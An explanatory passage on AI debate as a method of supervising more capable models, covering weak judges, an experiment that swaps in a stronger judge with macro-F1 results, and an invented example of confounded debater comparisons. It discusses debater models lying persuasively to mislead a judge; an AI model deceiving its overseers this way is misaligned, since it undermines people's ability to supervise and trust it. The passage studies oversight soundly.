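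A judge model that is weaker than the debaters at reasoning is usually weaker in many other ways too. A small model may lose track of a long exchange or misunderstand its instructions. A human expert supervising a much more capable system would probably have neither problem, but might not see why a step in a proof is false. People may therefore judge debates better than poor results with a small judge suggest.

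*Humans Correct Their Judgments* used general benchmarks to check that the debaters were more capable than the AI judges. The researchers argue that this comparison covers more abilities, including persuasion, than a difference in access to a text, but acknowledge that it is a limited measure. They considered the gap largest when the judges were people or small open models. Yet debate made people more accurate and the small models less accurate, so the size of the gap alone isn't enough to predict whether debate will help.

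People are more realistic judges, but experiments can give them help that a real supervisor wouldn't have. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate so that the judges could learn from their mistakes. A supervisor can't get that feedback when the right answer is unknown.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) propose a third approach for future work, which is to give the debaters tools that the judge lacks, such as the ability to run code. The judge would then have to decide whether to trust a result it couldn't reproduce. But as with a hidden text, the judge might still reason as well as the debaters.

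### Changing only the judge

Elasky and colleagues ran one experiment that changed only the judge. They took the programming debates and consultancies from their larger Qwen pair, kept the solutions and speeches the same, and replaced the judge with a stronger one, the same model as the debaters. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores.

| What the judge saw | Original judge | Stronger judge |
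|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| One critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

When Elasky and colleagues switched to a stronger judge but kept the same debaters, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3, almost entirely because the stronger judge did better without a critic. If they had replaced the debaters too, they couldn't have told whether the critic had become less useful or the judge had needed it less.

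Replacing only the debaters is harder to do cleanly, because a new debater usually differs from the old one in several ways.

### When a new debater changes several things at once

Suppose a laboratory replaces its debater with a newer model that argues better, reads long texts better and is more reluctant to lie. The laboratory also switches from 7,000-token stories to 70,000-token novels. Judge accuracy is 76%, the same as before, so the researchers conclude that longer texts do no harm. These invented figures show what they would have found if they had tested every combination:

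| | Stories | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| **Older debater** | 76% | 60% |
| **Newer debater** | 88% | 76% |

The longer texts reduced accuracy by 16 points with the older debater and 12 with the newer one. This was missed because the older model was tested only on stories and the newer one only on novels, so the better model made up for the longer text.

Testing all four combinations separates the effect of length from the effect of the model. It doesn't explain why accuracy on stories rises from 76% to 88% with the newer model, which may make stronger honest arguments or weaker misleading ones.

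Debates between the two models could help separate these explanations. Suppose accuracy is 80% when the newer model argues honestly against the older one, and 85% when the newer model lies and the older one is honest. Most of the improvement then comes from the fact that the newer model lies less convincingly than the older one. To find out whether it lies badly because lies are hard to defend or because its honesty training discourages lying, the researchers would need a version of the same model without that training.
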